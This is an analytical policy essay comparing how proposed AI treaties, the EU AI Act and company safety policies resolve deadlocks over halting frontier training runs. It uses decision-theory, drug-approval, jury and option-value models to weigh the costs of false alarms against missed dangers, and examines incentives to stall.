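An earlier version of the treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Under Article III of that version, an International Superintelligence Agency would have a council of fifteen states, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each state would have one vote, and the permanent members would have no veto.

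This council also tries for consensus first. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it votes, and a change needs a majority of the members present and voting. A seven-to-seven tie therefore leaves the old rule in place, as a single refusal would in the later draft, but ties should be much rarer than refusals. Emergency changes again lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them, but here a majority is enough.

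A minority could still block decisions by staying away. The council needs two-thirds of its members, which is ten, to be present. If six stayed away, it could not vote, and the article has no fallback for a missing quorum. The five permanent members and one ally could therefore let an emergency limit expire without voting against it. But with exactly ten members present, six votes would be enough to extend the limit for everybody.

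Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency has thirty days to respond when a state reports a planned run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and no response counts as approval. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, so a run could wait indefinitely, but only if the agency gives notice of each extension. The state may appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delay. The later draft has nearly the opposite rule for new runs, which must wait until two inspectors sign.

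The agency can pause a run on the same terms as the technical body in the later draft. No state has a veto, so none could single-handedly lift a pause on its own run. The article does not make clear whether a majority of the council could lift one under its general power of oversight.

Judging by the texts, the earlier version would produce decisions more reliably, but the United States and China would have to accept that eight other governments could outvote them. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council by arguing that the agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to consent, and that the two leading AI powers would have outsized influence anyway. They accept a higher risk of deadlock to get a treaty that the two countries might conceivably sign.

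### Drafts without a rule for disagreement

Other proposals specify when training should stop but give less guidance on who decides in a dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under the treaty, national AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's) would periodically examine models above a computing threshold during development.

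Two consecutive sentences of the recommendations imply different defaults when the institutes suspect a danger but cannot establish it. In the first, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that development stops if they remain in doubt. In the second, states should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that development continues until they reach that conclusion.

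The difference would probably decide many cases. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that shows a dangerous capability in a test is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. With evidence like this, an institute that had to be convinced of safety might hold back many models, while one that had to establish danger might stop hardly any.

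The proposal also has no rule for disagreements between institutes, which seem likely. An institute may be able to carry out the most thorough tests only on models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. If the American institute cleared an American model and the British institute objected, the states would have no clear recommendation on whether to stop training. States parties bear the ultimate responsibility for pausing development, so in practice the run would continue until the American government stopped it. Scholefield and colleagues also don't specify whether training may continue while the institutes are still arguing.

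An older proposal has a much firmer default. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban outright the development and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. States would negotiate to set up an international agency, which could lift the ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. If the agency were divided over the evidence, the ban would presumably stay. It would also stay if the negotiations failed and the agency were never created, because nobody else has the express power to lift it.

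The default is weaker when the parties deadlock over lowering the threshold. Miotti expected the threshold to need lowering as algorithms improve, and his treaty obliges the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, but it has no voting rule and no rule for a review that ends without agreement. The old threshold would presumably remain in force and become more permissive every year. His draft lacks the ban on algorithmic research that Scher and colleagues use to slow that loosening.

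Miotti's treaty would also prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computing. If states disagreed about whether a system fell into either category, they would have to settle the dispute by consultation, negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Each state would enforce the treaty on its own territory, so no international body could overrule a government that denied a domestic developer's system had reached human level. Other states could report the project to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

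*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips, supply chains and licences that would prevent training above a computing threshold. It does not use tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because such tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. As in MIRI's draft, members would not need to agree that a particular run was dangerous.

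The disagreement could return when the threshold needed changing. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest convening an expert panel regularly and giving regulators the power to revise the number quickly. They would lower it when a model matched the previous state of the art on broad tests with less computing. When they discuss the panel, they do not say how it would vote or what would happen if the experts were split. In that case, the existing threshold would presumably stay. One of their mechanisms, a hardware licence that chips need to keep running, could make halting the default even if no official acted.

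### Rules that already apply

The European Union's binding rules on frontier models apply across 27 countries. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. If the developer fails, stricter duties apply, including testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The developer bears the burden of proof, as it would in a halt-by-default system, but training can continue under closer supervision.

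Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. If the Commission could not decide, the model would stay on the market. Article 93 does not list an order to stop a training run, so even a unanimous Commission would have more power over the sale of a finished model than over its training.

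Changes to the threshold follow the opposite rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the Commission can update the number without full approval from the European Parliament. It adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, objects within three months, a period that can be extended by three more. An objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament, or a qualified majority, which is weighted by population, in the Council. In the school budget model's terms, the Commission writes the proposal, and the proposal is also the default. The Commission could use this to tighten the rule or to relax it.

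Company frameworks do not depend on a vote among states, but they still need a default for cases in which staff cannot tell whether a model is safe enough. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, training continues unless Anthropic's leaders decide to stop it.

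In September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce a safety case before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. Reinforcement learning is the later, reward-based stage of training, and a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set limit. Under a rule like this, training would halt by default, because the run waits until somebody accepts the developer's case. If a regulator's experts were split, the run would presumably stay stopped. If OpenAI assessed its own safety cases, it would keep much the same control that it already has over its current pause.

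The table sets out the default for each situation and who has to act for training to stop. Where the drafters gave no rule, it shows the most natural reading of the text.

| Text | Situation | Default if the decision-makers are split | Who must act for training to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Run above 10^24 FLOP | Training stays banned | No further decision needed |
| Scher and colleagues | Council decision to change the rules | Old rules stay | Both Council members, if the change is a stricter limit |
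| Scher and colleagues | Emergency limit after thirty days | Limit lapses | Both Council members |
| Scher and colleagues | New run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Run does not start | Nobody; both inspectors must act for it to start |
| Scher and colleagues | Pause order that the home state vetoes | Training probably continues | The technical body, with no veto from either member |
| If Anyone Builds It | Emergency limit after thirty days | Limit lapses | A majority of members present and voting |
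| If Anyone Builds It | New run, no response from the agency | Run may start after thirty days | The agency, by refusing or extending its review |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Safety institutes disagree | No rule; the wording points both ways | The institutes, then the state where the run takes place |
| Miotti | Agency divided over lifting the ban | Ban stays | No further decision needed |
| Miotti | Yearly review fails to lower the threshold | No rule; the old threshold presumably stays | The parties, by agreeing on a lower number |
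| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Expert panel split over the threshold | No voting rule given; the old threshold presumably stays | The panel or the regulators |
| EU AI Act | Commission cannot agree on a measure | Model stays on the market | No EU body has an express power to stop a run |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council fall short of an objection | The Commission's new threshold takes effect | Not applicable, since the threshold brings duties and no halt |
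| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Company does not decide to pause | Training continues | Anthropic's leaders |
| OpenAI's position, September 2026 | Assessors split over a safety case | Run would presumably stay stopped | Nobody; the developer must make its case to continue |

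## When do the costs of error favour halting, and when continuing?

Drafters can use a short formula to compare the harm that each default does when it is wrong.

### The threshold

Call the cost of a false alarm (a halt of training that was not dangerous) F, the cost of a missed danger (dangerous training that continues) M, and the probability that the run is dangerous p. A halt is a mistake only if the run was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Continuing is a mistake only if the run was dangerous, so its expected cost is p × M. Halting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

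p > F / (F + M).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so governments have to judge how many false alarms they would accept to prevent one missed danger, but they don't have to put a sum of money on a catastrophe. If a missed danger is 50 times as costly as a false alarm, they should halt any run with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If it is four times as costly, the threshold is 20%, and if it is one and a half times as costly, 40%. These ratios are illustrative, and nobody has measured either cost for an AI training run.

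As long as missing a danger is worse than halting a safe run, the probability of danger needed to justify halting is below 50%, so a run that is probably safe can still be worth halting.

### What a test result adds

Suppose, again for illustration, that 5% of runs are dangerous, and that testers flag 80% of the dangerous runs and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 runs, they flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A flagged run therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 of 135). This is much lower than 80% because safe runs are much more common. A run that the testers clear still has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous (10 of 865).

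| Cost of a missed danger | Halt if p is above | No test yet (p = 5%) | Testers flag the run (p = 30%) | Testers clear the run (p = 1.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50F | 2% | Halt | Halt | Continue |
| 4F | 20% | Continue | Halt | Continue |
| 1.5F | 40% | Continue | Continue | Continue |

For a flagged run, the two defaults are equally good when M is about 2.4 times F (95 divided by 40). Halting is the better default above that ratio, and continuing is better below it. The break-even ratio is 19 for an untested run and about 86 for a cleared run, so a government that put M at 100F would want to halt even cleared runs.

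Two governments could read the same test report correctly, accept the same costs, and still disagree because they began with different estimates of the risk. If one believed beforehand that 1% of such runs were dangerous, a flag would raise its estimate to about 7%. If the other began at 20%, the flag would raise its estimate to 67%. With M at 4F, the first should vote to continue and the second to halt.

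### Drug approval

Medicine has much better data for this kind of calculation. In the United States, a new drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it works, which is a form of halt-by-default. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked whether this is the right figure for the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs.

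They measured the harm from both mistakes on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient. Rejecting a drug that works leaves the disease untreated, so they set the harm from that mistake equal to the disease's severity. They estimated the severity of 25 leading causes of death from American data on illness and death in 2010, and assumed that each drug had a 50% chance of working. They then found the trial size and pass mark that minimised expected harm, including the harm to patients who wait while the trial runs.

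| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Patients per group in the best trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |

The usual 2.5% limit on the chance of a false positive is too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer. The best trial for pancreatic cancer is also less than half the usual size, because so many patients would die while waiting for more evidence. In the journal version, which has the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gave optimal limits of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

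The threshold formula explains this difference. For a drug, M is the cost of the side effects and F is the cost of leaving the disease untreated. With the severity figures above, a regulator should reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if the probability that it is useless exceeds 91%, but should reject a prostate cancer drug if that probability exceeds 42%.

The starting probability also matters a great deal. When Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best error rate rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. An AI council would be much less sure of its starting probability than drug regulators are, and would have no past cases from which to estimate M. The study supports setting a rule's strictness by the costs of error, but it cannot be used to estimate those costs for AI.

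### What a split vote reveals

Choosing a default requires an estimate of p, the probability that a run is dangerous given that the council has deadlocked over it. That probability depends on why the members voted as they did, so a deadlock alone doesn't justify setting p at 50%. If p were 50%, halting would be the better default whenever M was larger than F.

The seven-member council that needs five votes might split four to three in favour of a finding. If each member had run an independent test, as accurate as the one above, and voted on its result, the run would be about 70% likely to be dangerous, because a safe model would very rarely fail four tests out of seven. If all seven had read the same report and split over how much they minded a delay, the vote would add no information beyond the report, and p would still be 30%.

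With seven independent tests and only three votes for a finding, p is about 6%. A single government that voted to protect its own company could therefore lower the apparent probability from 70% to 6%. It would be safer to estimate p from the test results than from the votes.

The standard theory of collective verdicts, which goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, assumes that judges vote on independent evidence, so each additional vote to convict makes guilt more likely. *When Consensus Acquits* examines what happens if somebody can capture the judges. An honest panel is hardest to tell from a captured one when the vote is unanimous, so a few dissenting votes can make a conviction more believable. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. Similarly, a finding against a Chinese developer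 would probably be better evidence if some of China's allies had voted for it than if only its rivals had.

### Unanimity and error

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that requiring unanimity can increase both false alarms and missed dangers, although people often assume it reduces the first and increases the second. This can happen because a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt should therefore consider what it would imply if all the others believed the defendant guilty, and may decide to convict after all. In the paper's model, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may even rise with the size of the jury.

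Their reasoning carries over to a council of seven that can halt training only by a unanimous finding of danger. Suppose each member has private evidence that is right 80% of the time, safe and dangerous runs are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad. If everyone voted on their own evidence, a dangerous run would get all seven votes only 21% of the time. Members who understand this do better to vote to halt about two-thirds of the time even when their own evidence points to safety. The council then halts about 12% of safe runs and lets 37% of dangerous ones continue. With a simple majority, each error would occur only about 3% of the time.

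If the same council needed unanimity to let training proceed, the figures would swap, and it would halt 37% of safe runs and miss 12% of dangerous ones. Under unanimity, the default determines which mistake is more common. Drafters who fear missed dangers more than the members do should choose halt-by-default, though either default does much worse than a simple majority.

The result is limited because *Convicting the Innocent* treats anything short of unanimity as an acquittal and assumes that jurors don't talk before they vote. In a real trial they do, and a jury that cannot agree may cause a mistrial. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds discussion and mistrials to the model and defends the unanimity rule. On a council, the equivalent of a mistrial would be a deadlock that sends the run back to the testers.

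*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. The group verdicts matched the theory less closely, so the error rates above are only a rough guide. The theory also assumes that members want the right answer, but governments voting on a rival's training run might not.

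### How long the halt lasts

F, the cost of halting a safe run, grows with each month of the halt. Suppose that a missed danger would cost as much as halting a safe run for 24 months. The probability of danger above which a halt is justified would then be about 2% for a halt of two weeks, 20% for six months and 40% for sixteen months. If the probability of danger were 30%, a halt would be justified only if it lasted no more than about ten months.

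The costs of error may therefore favour halting at one vote and continuing at another. When a council first votes, the proposed halt may be short, and the testers may have only just flagged the run. When it votes on whether to prolong the halt, F is larger, and p may have fallen if the testers have searched in the meantime and found nothing. The same governments, with the same view of M, could reasonably want training to stop after the first deadlock and resume after the second.

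The formula also assumes that halting prevents the harm. If nobody learns anything or adds safeguards during a halt, the halt only delays the danger. A short halt therefore gets most of its value from what people do in that time.

### Option value

Developers can usually resume a halted run from a checkpoint, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model or an engineered virus once it has spread. M already includes the size of such a harm, but its permanence also matters. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own because it leaves both choices open. Economists call this quasi-option value, or option value.

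The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with a forest that farmers could clear for crops. The value of the crops is fairly certain, but the forest may or may not contain valuable genetic material. Clearing it now can't be undone, whereas farmers who wait can find out what it contains and still clear it later. A cost-benefit study that compares only clearing now with preserving forever leaves out the best choice, which is to wait.

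Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, analyse the case in which waiting resolves the uncertainty completely. For a training run, let G be the gain from training during the waiting period and B the later benefit if the run turns out to be safe. With no prospect of learning more, going ahead is better when G + (1 − p) × B exceeds p × M. If waiting would settle the question, going ahead is better only when G alone exceeds p × M. B drops out because a government that waits can still have it. A minister who argues against a short pause by citing AI's eventual benefits to medicine is therefore counting a benefit that the pause would only postpone. Fisher and Hanemann stress that going ahead at once can still be right if G is large enough.

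Real tests are less conclusive, but waiting can still be worthwhile. Suppose that stopping a safe run for good would cost 100 and letting a dangerous one finish would cost 150. Testers have flagged the run, and the probability p that it is dangerous is about 30%, below the 40% threshold for stopping. Continuing has an expected cost of 44, and stopping for good 70. The council could instead pause training for a month, at a cost of 5, and order a second test as accurate as the first and independent of it. It would stop the run if the second test also flagged it, and otherwise let it resume. The expected cost would fall to about 21, less than half that of continuing. This includes 5 for the pause, 7 for stopping safe runs that are flagged twice, and 9 for dangerous runs that pass the second test.

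The testers might be able to run the second test during training. In this example, pausing is still worth 5 if a dangerous run has more than about a one-in-seven chance of doing its harm during that month.

Option value is easy to exaggerate. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests which found that option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest properly. Option value was much larger in a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, where the chance to learn more before committing was worth more than 75% of what people would pay.

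### When waiting is worth less

A halt gives the council an option only if the council can act on what it learns. Members who deadlock over a finding may deadlock again over lifting the halt, even after good news from the testers. If the halt lasts until enough members vote to end it, the pause in the last example could easily become permanent, and the expected cost would go back towards 70. The option-value case for halting is therefore strongest when the halt can end without a vote. Martimort and Guillouet study a similar problem in *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*. They treat precaution as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, and ask when such a cap is worth having even though it prevents people from responding to news.

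Some information may also be available only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann discuss oil off the coast of California, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. This strengthens the case for some development, though a few wells may be enough. They thought environmental questions were usually different, because biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it.

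AI training falls somewhere between the two. During a halt, testers can examine the latest checkpoint for months, which may be enough to show whether it can break into networks. But they cannot learn what the system could do after another month of training without training it. Halting therefore loses little information if the dispute is about the present model, but the council would learn more from a limited continuation under inspection if the dispute is about what further training would produce.

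A halt can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor a stable climate, once lost, can be recovered. A halted AI developer may permanently lose staff, customers and its lead over rivals who do not halt, and patients may die whom a medicine would have saved had it arrived a year earlier. Any part of B that the delay destroys goes back into the calculation in favour of continuing. Permanent harm on one side does not settle the matter, so the council has to compare the size and likelihood of the harms on both sides.

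Economists have become more cautious about the general argument for precaution. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, linked option value to the precautionary principle and identified conditions under which the principle is efficient. In the later *Option Value and Precaution*, they wrote that the case for precaution has "a weak economic basis" because other effects can offset the option value. For example, people may set more aside for a more uncertain future. Gollier and Treich had also argued in 2003 that precautionary policies were unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. AI is an obvious candidate for this problem, since a developer that waits bears the losses from delay while everybody shares the added safety.

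### How developers have handled unresolved evidence

In 2026, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a model that might have crossed a danger threshold. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023, sorts models by risk, with Critical as the highest level and High as the second-highest. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

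OpenAI had already used precautionary labels. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), it warned in June 2025 that coming models might pose a high risk of helping with bioweapons, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating. By December it was planning as though each new model could reach a High rating in cybersecurity.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said of its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The tests were preliminary and the company had made no finding, but it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that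 the model did meet the Critical threshold.

"Cannot rule out" is a standard under which safety must be shown, as it must under halt-by-default. Under the formula, a developer that acts on a mere possibility either thinks M is much larger than F or has found a way to make F small. OpenAI at least made F small, since the measures affected only part of its work and the doubt lasted less than four weeks. The extra tests then resolved the question, in line with the option value argument. The suspicion proved right, but one case cannot show how often such precautions are false alarms. OpenAI was also judging its own model, with no other party to disagree.

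The safeguards on the finished model will produce false alarms too. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and slow or stop tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, users may get to review a flagged action. When another company's software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, a flagged task stops. A stopped task is usually easy to repeat, so a halting default makes sense for these safeguards even if most alarms are false.

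### If the stakes are extreme

Some people believe a missed danger could mean human extinction. If M is a million times F, the threshold is about one in a million. Nobody could show that a frontier run is safer than that, so every run would have to halt, and testing it first would be pointless. But someone who thinks a halt would hand the world to a hostile dictatorship can make F just as large. When both numbers are enormous, the formula's result depends only on what each person already believed.

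Very high stakes can still set a useful standard for tests. If M is 1,000F and 5% of runs are dangerous, a clean result justifies continuing only if the test misses fewer than about 1.7% of dangerous runs. The 80% test above falls far short of that, but a council could fund a better one. If M were 1,000,000F, the test could miss only about one dangerous run in 58,000, which no plausible test will achieve.

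A government that believes in the higher ratio should therefore ask for a ban that applies without any finding, like the one in Article IV of MIRI's draft. It has little reason to bargain over what happens after a deadlock.

The formula includes all of M × p as a benefit of halting, which assumes that a halt removes the whole danger. If a 90-day halt would lower the chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth of its present level, only a hundredth of M × p counts in its favour. This makes the choice less sensitive to enormous values of M, the size of the harm, although a small reduction in a very large risk can still be worth a great deal.

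Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle, which would require regulators to prohibit or control activities whenever there is an uncertain risk of significant harm, and thinks uncertainty alone is no reason for restriction. He does want regulators to consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of more information. Both would often favour a pause for testing after a deadlock, but not an indefinite one.

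### If most alarms are false

In the example with a 5% starting probability, 95 of every 135 flagged runs are safe. A council that halted every flagged run would be wrong about 70% of the time, and its first five halts would have a one-in-six chance of all being false alarms. Governments and developers might then conclude that the tests were worthless, start hiding their runs and ignore a later warning.

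The loss of trust from false alarms belongs in F. With M at four times F, the council should halt a flagged run, because 30% is above the threshold of 20%. If the loss of trust doubles the cost of each false alarm, the threshold rises to 33% and the council should let the run continue. Nobody knows whether the cost would double, so a state that supports halting at 30% is relying on a guess about how other states will react.

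A second independent test helps much more than a change of default. If the council made a halt permanent only after a run had failed both tests, the share of permanent halts that were false alarms would fall from about 70% to 23%. The council would also miss more of the dangerous runs, since each test catches only 80% of them.

Members might tolerate false alarms better if they knew the expected rate beforehand. OpenAI told its customers about Astra's mistaken flags before the broad release. A council could likewise publish its expected rate of false alarms, so that the first few harmless halts would not make the testers look incompetent. Missed dangers also destroy trust, and a council that let a run continue after a warning might not survive the first serious accident.

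## Which default gives states a reason to stall?

The comparison of the harm from each error treated a deadlock as an honest disagreement about danger. Some members may also want a deadlock because it gives them the default outcome they prefer.

In the council of seven that needs five votes, three members can block a decision. Under continue-by-default, they might be the state whose run is under challenge and two of its allies. They can ask for another round of tests, dispute the testers' methods or send a delegate without instructions, and training goes on in the meantime. If the run needs two more months, the home state only has to delay the decision for that long.

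Under halt-by-default, the developer's rivals gain from the same stalling tactics. Once the run has stopped, three of them can keep the developer's chips idle for as long as they refuse to clear the run.

Stalling carries some risk even for the side the default favours. An accident would probably hurt the home state first, so a home government that privately believes the test results has a reason to settle. A rival that blocks a safe run may need the home state's vote next year. But these harms are uncertain and would come later, while the benefit of delay grows every week.

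### Weak allegations

Under continue-by-default, a groundless allegation achieves little because the accuser needs five votes to halt a run, and the run continues if the vote deadlocks. Under halt-by-default, an accuser with two allies can stop a rival's run without proving anything.

Suppose a state challenges ten safe runs. If an allegation alone is enough to open a case, and each run has to pause during the 30 days of deliberation, the developers lose a total of 300 days of training even if the council clears all ten. If the council deadlocks every time and each deadlock brings a 90-day halt, they lose another 900. The accuser would do much less damage if the council could only consider runs that testers had flagged, because at the 10% rate of false flags in the earlier example, about one of the ten runs would come before it.

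Trade law has a filter of this kind. Governments may put extra duties on imports that foreign firms sell below their normal price, a practice known as dumping, so domestic producers have an interest in accusing their competitors of it. The Anti-Dumping Agreement, quoted in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024), requires an application for an investigation to include evidence of the dumping, the harm and the link between them. "Simple assertion, unsubstantiated by relevant evidence" is not enough, and the authorities must check the evidence before opening one.

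An AI agreement could copy this rule, but it would have to require fairly little evidence. The developer usually holds the best evidence of a dangerous capability, and an honest accuser may have only a leaked log or a worried employee's account. The trade agreement allows for this problem by requiring only information that is "reasonably available to the applicant". Drafters could also discourage weak allegations, for instance by suspending a state's right to open cases for a year after testers clear two runs it challenged.

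### Before and after the deadline

Members can stall either to postpone the deadline or to reach it without a decision. The interim rule determines who gains from postponement and the default determines who gains from deadlock, so the two kinds of stalling may benefit different sides.

| Interim rule | Default | Who gains if deliberation drags on | Who gains from a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Continue | Home state | Home state |
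| Training continues | Halt | Home state | Rivals |
| Training pauses | Continue | Rivals | Home state |
| Training pauses | Halt | Rivals | Rivals |

When both rules favour the same side, that side has no reason to compromise at any stage. When each rule favours a different side, both sides have something to fear, but they also have a reason to try to move the deadline. If training continues during deliberation and stops after a deadlock, the home state will try to make the deliberation last longer than the training run, perhaps by giving the testers access to a few files at a time.

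If training pauses during deliberation and resumes after a deadlock, the rivals can bring a new case as soon as the last one ends. Twelve allegations a year, each with a 30-day pause, would stop training for 360 days. Without a limit on repeat allegations against the same run, an agreement that lets training continue by default could still halt it almost permanently.

A clock that no member can stop, like the one in the Iran nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, removes the simplest way to stall. But if the 30 days begin only when the home state hands over its evidence, and training continues until then, the home state can delay the start indefinitely. Starting the clock on the day of the allegation avoids this. If the run is already paused, the home state wants to hand over the evidence quickly, so the clock can safely start when the evidence arrives.

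### Who has to show the evidence

How much of its secret evidence the home state shows the other members depends on whether it needs their votes.

Under halt-by-default, the home state needs five votes to resume training, so it has a good reason to open its files. Under continue-by-default, the suspicious members need the five votes, and any damaging evidence the home state handed over would help them. The home state may even withhold reassuring evidence, because sharing it gains nothing and the files may contain commercial or military secrets.

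The default also affects how much members can infer when a state refuses to open its files. Take the earlier example of a flagged run with a 30% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that under halt-by-default, 90% of home states with a safe run would open their files, but only 20% of those with a dangerous one. A refusal would then raise the probability of danger to about 77%. If the shares under continue-by-default were 30% and 10%, a refusal would raise it only to about 36%, because most states would refuse whether or not their run was dangerous. These percentages are invented, but a refusal becomes more informative whenever states with safe runs have a strong reason to open their files.

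Rivals can abuse this arrangement by asking for the test logs, then the attack code, then the model. Each request prolongs the halt and may also get them valuable secrets. If three members want the halt to last whatever the evidence shows, the home state cannot win five votes however much it discloses, so it has no reason to disclose anything. Halt-by-default therefore encourages disclosure only while the home state can still persuade enough members. MIRI's draft is especially open to abuse because either country's inspector can hold up a new run indefinitely.

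One remedy is to list the required evidence in the agreement and let the testers, rather than the members, certify that the home state has supplied it. In a deadlock, the run would continue only if the testers had certified the evidence as complete. The home state would have a reason to open its files, and rivals would gain nothing by asking for more. But a dangerous run with a complete file would also continue if the council split, so the list would have to include tests that most members trust.

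### When both sides lose by waiting

Sometimes a deadlock hurts both sides and neither gives way. Economists call this a war of attrition, after a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one drops out.

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, working paper 1989; revised version in the American Economic Review, 1991) uses the model to explain why governments let debt and inflation grow long after everyone agrees that taxes must rise. Its examples include France, Germany and Italy after the First World War, where right and left disagreed about who should pay. Whichever group gives in bears more than half of the new taxes, so each waits for the other, although inflation harms both in the meantime.

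In the model, each group knows how much the delay hurts it but not how much it hurts the other. At every moment, it compares the harm from waiting a little longer with the expected gain, which is the chance that the other side gives in during that time multiplied by the advantage of not giving in first. It gives in when the harm is greater. The expected gain is large at first because the other side may be suffering badly and about to give in. As time passes, a group learns that its opponent is not among those hurt most by delay, and eventually it gives in itself.

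Alesina and Drazen also identified cases in which nobody waits. If everyone knows which side suffers more, that side concedes at once, because waiting would only add to its losses. If the two sides would share the burden equally, neither gains by holding out, so they settle immediately.

Most disputes over a single training run do not fit the model. When a halt costs the developer's state money every month and costs its rivals nothing, the rivals never need to concede. The home state can either give them what they want or accept the halt.

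A council is in a war of attrition when waiting hurts both sides, each is unsure how much it hurts the other, and whoever concedes first gets worse terms. This could happen if an accident led the United States and China to stop all frontier runs until they agreed on new safeguards, and each wanted the other to accept the more intrusive inspections. It could also happen under continue-by-default, if both governments feared the runs in both countries but each wanted the other to stop first.

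Suppose a halt covers two countries and ends as soon as one of them accepts the stricter inspections. Getting the other side to accept them is worth $12 billion to each government. The halt costs each government between nothing and $4 billion a month, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own cost. In a simplified version of the model, with constant costs and no interest, a government whose monthly cost is c billion dollars holds out for 12/c − 3 months.

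| Monthly cost of the halt | How long the government holds out |
|---|---|
| $4 billion | Gives in at once |
| $3 billion | 1 month |
| $2 billion | 3 months |
| $1 billion | 9 months |

Consider a government that loses $2 billion a month and would gain $12 billion if its opponent conceded. After three months without a concession, it knows that its opponent loses less than $2 billion a month, and the chance that the opponent will concede has fallen to about one in six per month. The expected gain from waiting another month is then one-sixth of $12 billion, or $2 billion, which no longer exceeds the cost. In general, a government keeps waiting until its opponent's monthly chance of conceding falls to the government's own monthly cost divided by its gain from a concession.

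In this example the halt lasts three months on average, and more than six months about one time in nine. If the prize were $24 billion, the average would be six months. If monthly costs ranged up to $8 billion instead of $4 billion, the average would be six weeks. Drafters can therefore shorten such a deadlock by making the burdens of a settlement more equal, for example, by requiring the same inspections in both countries.

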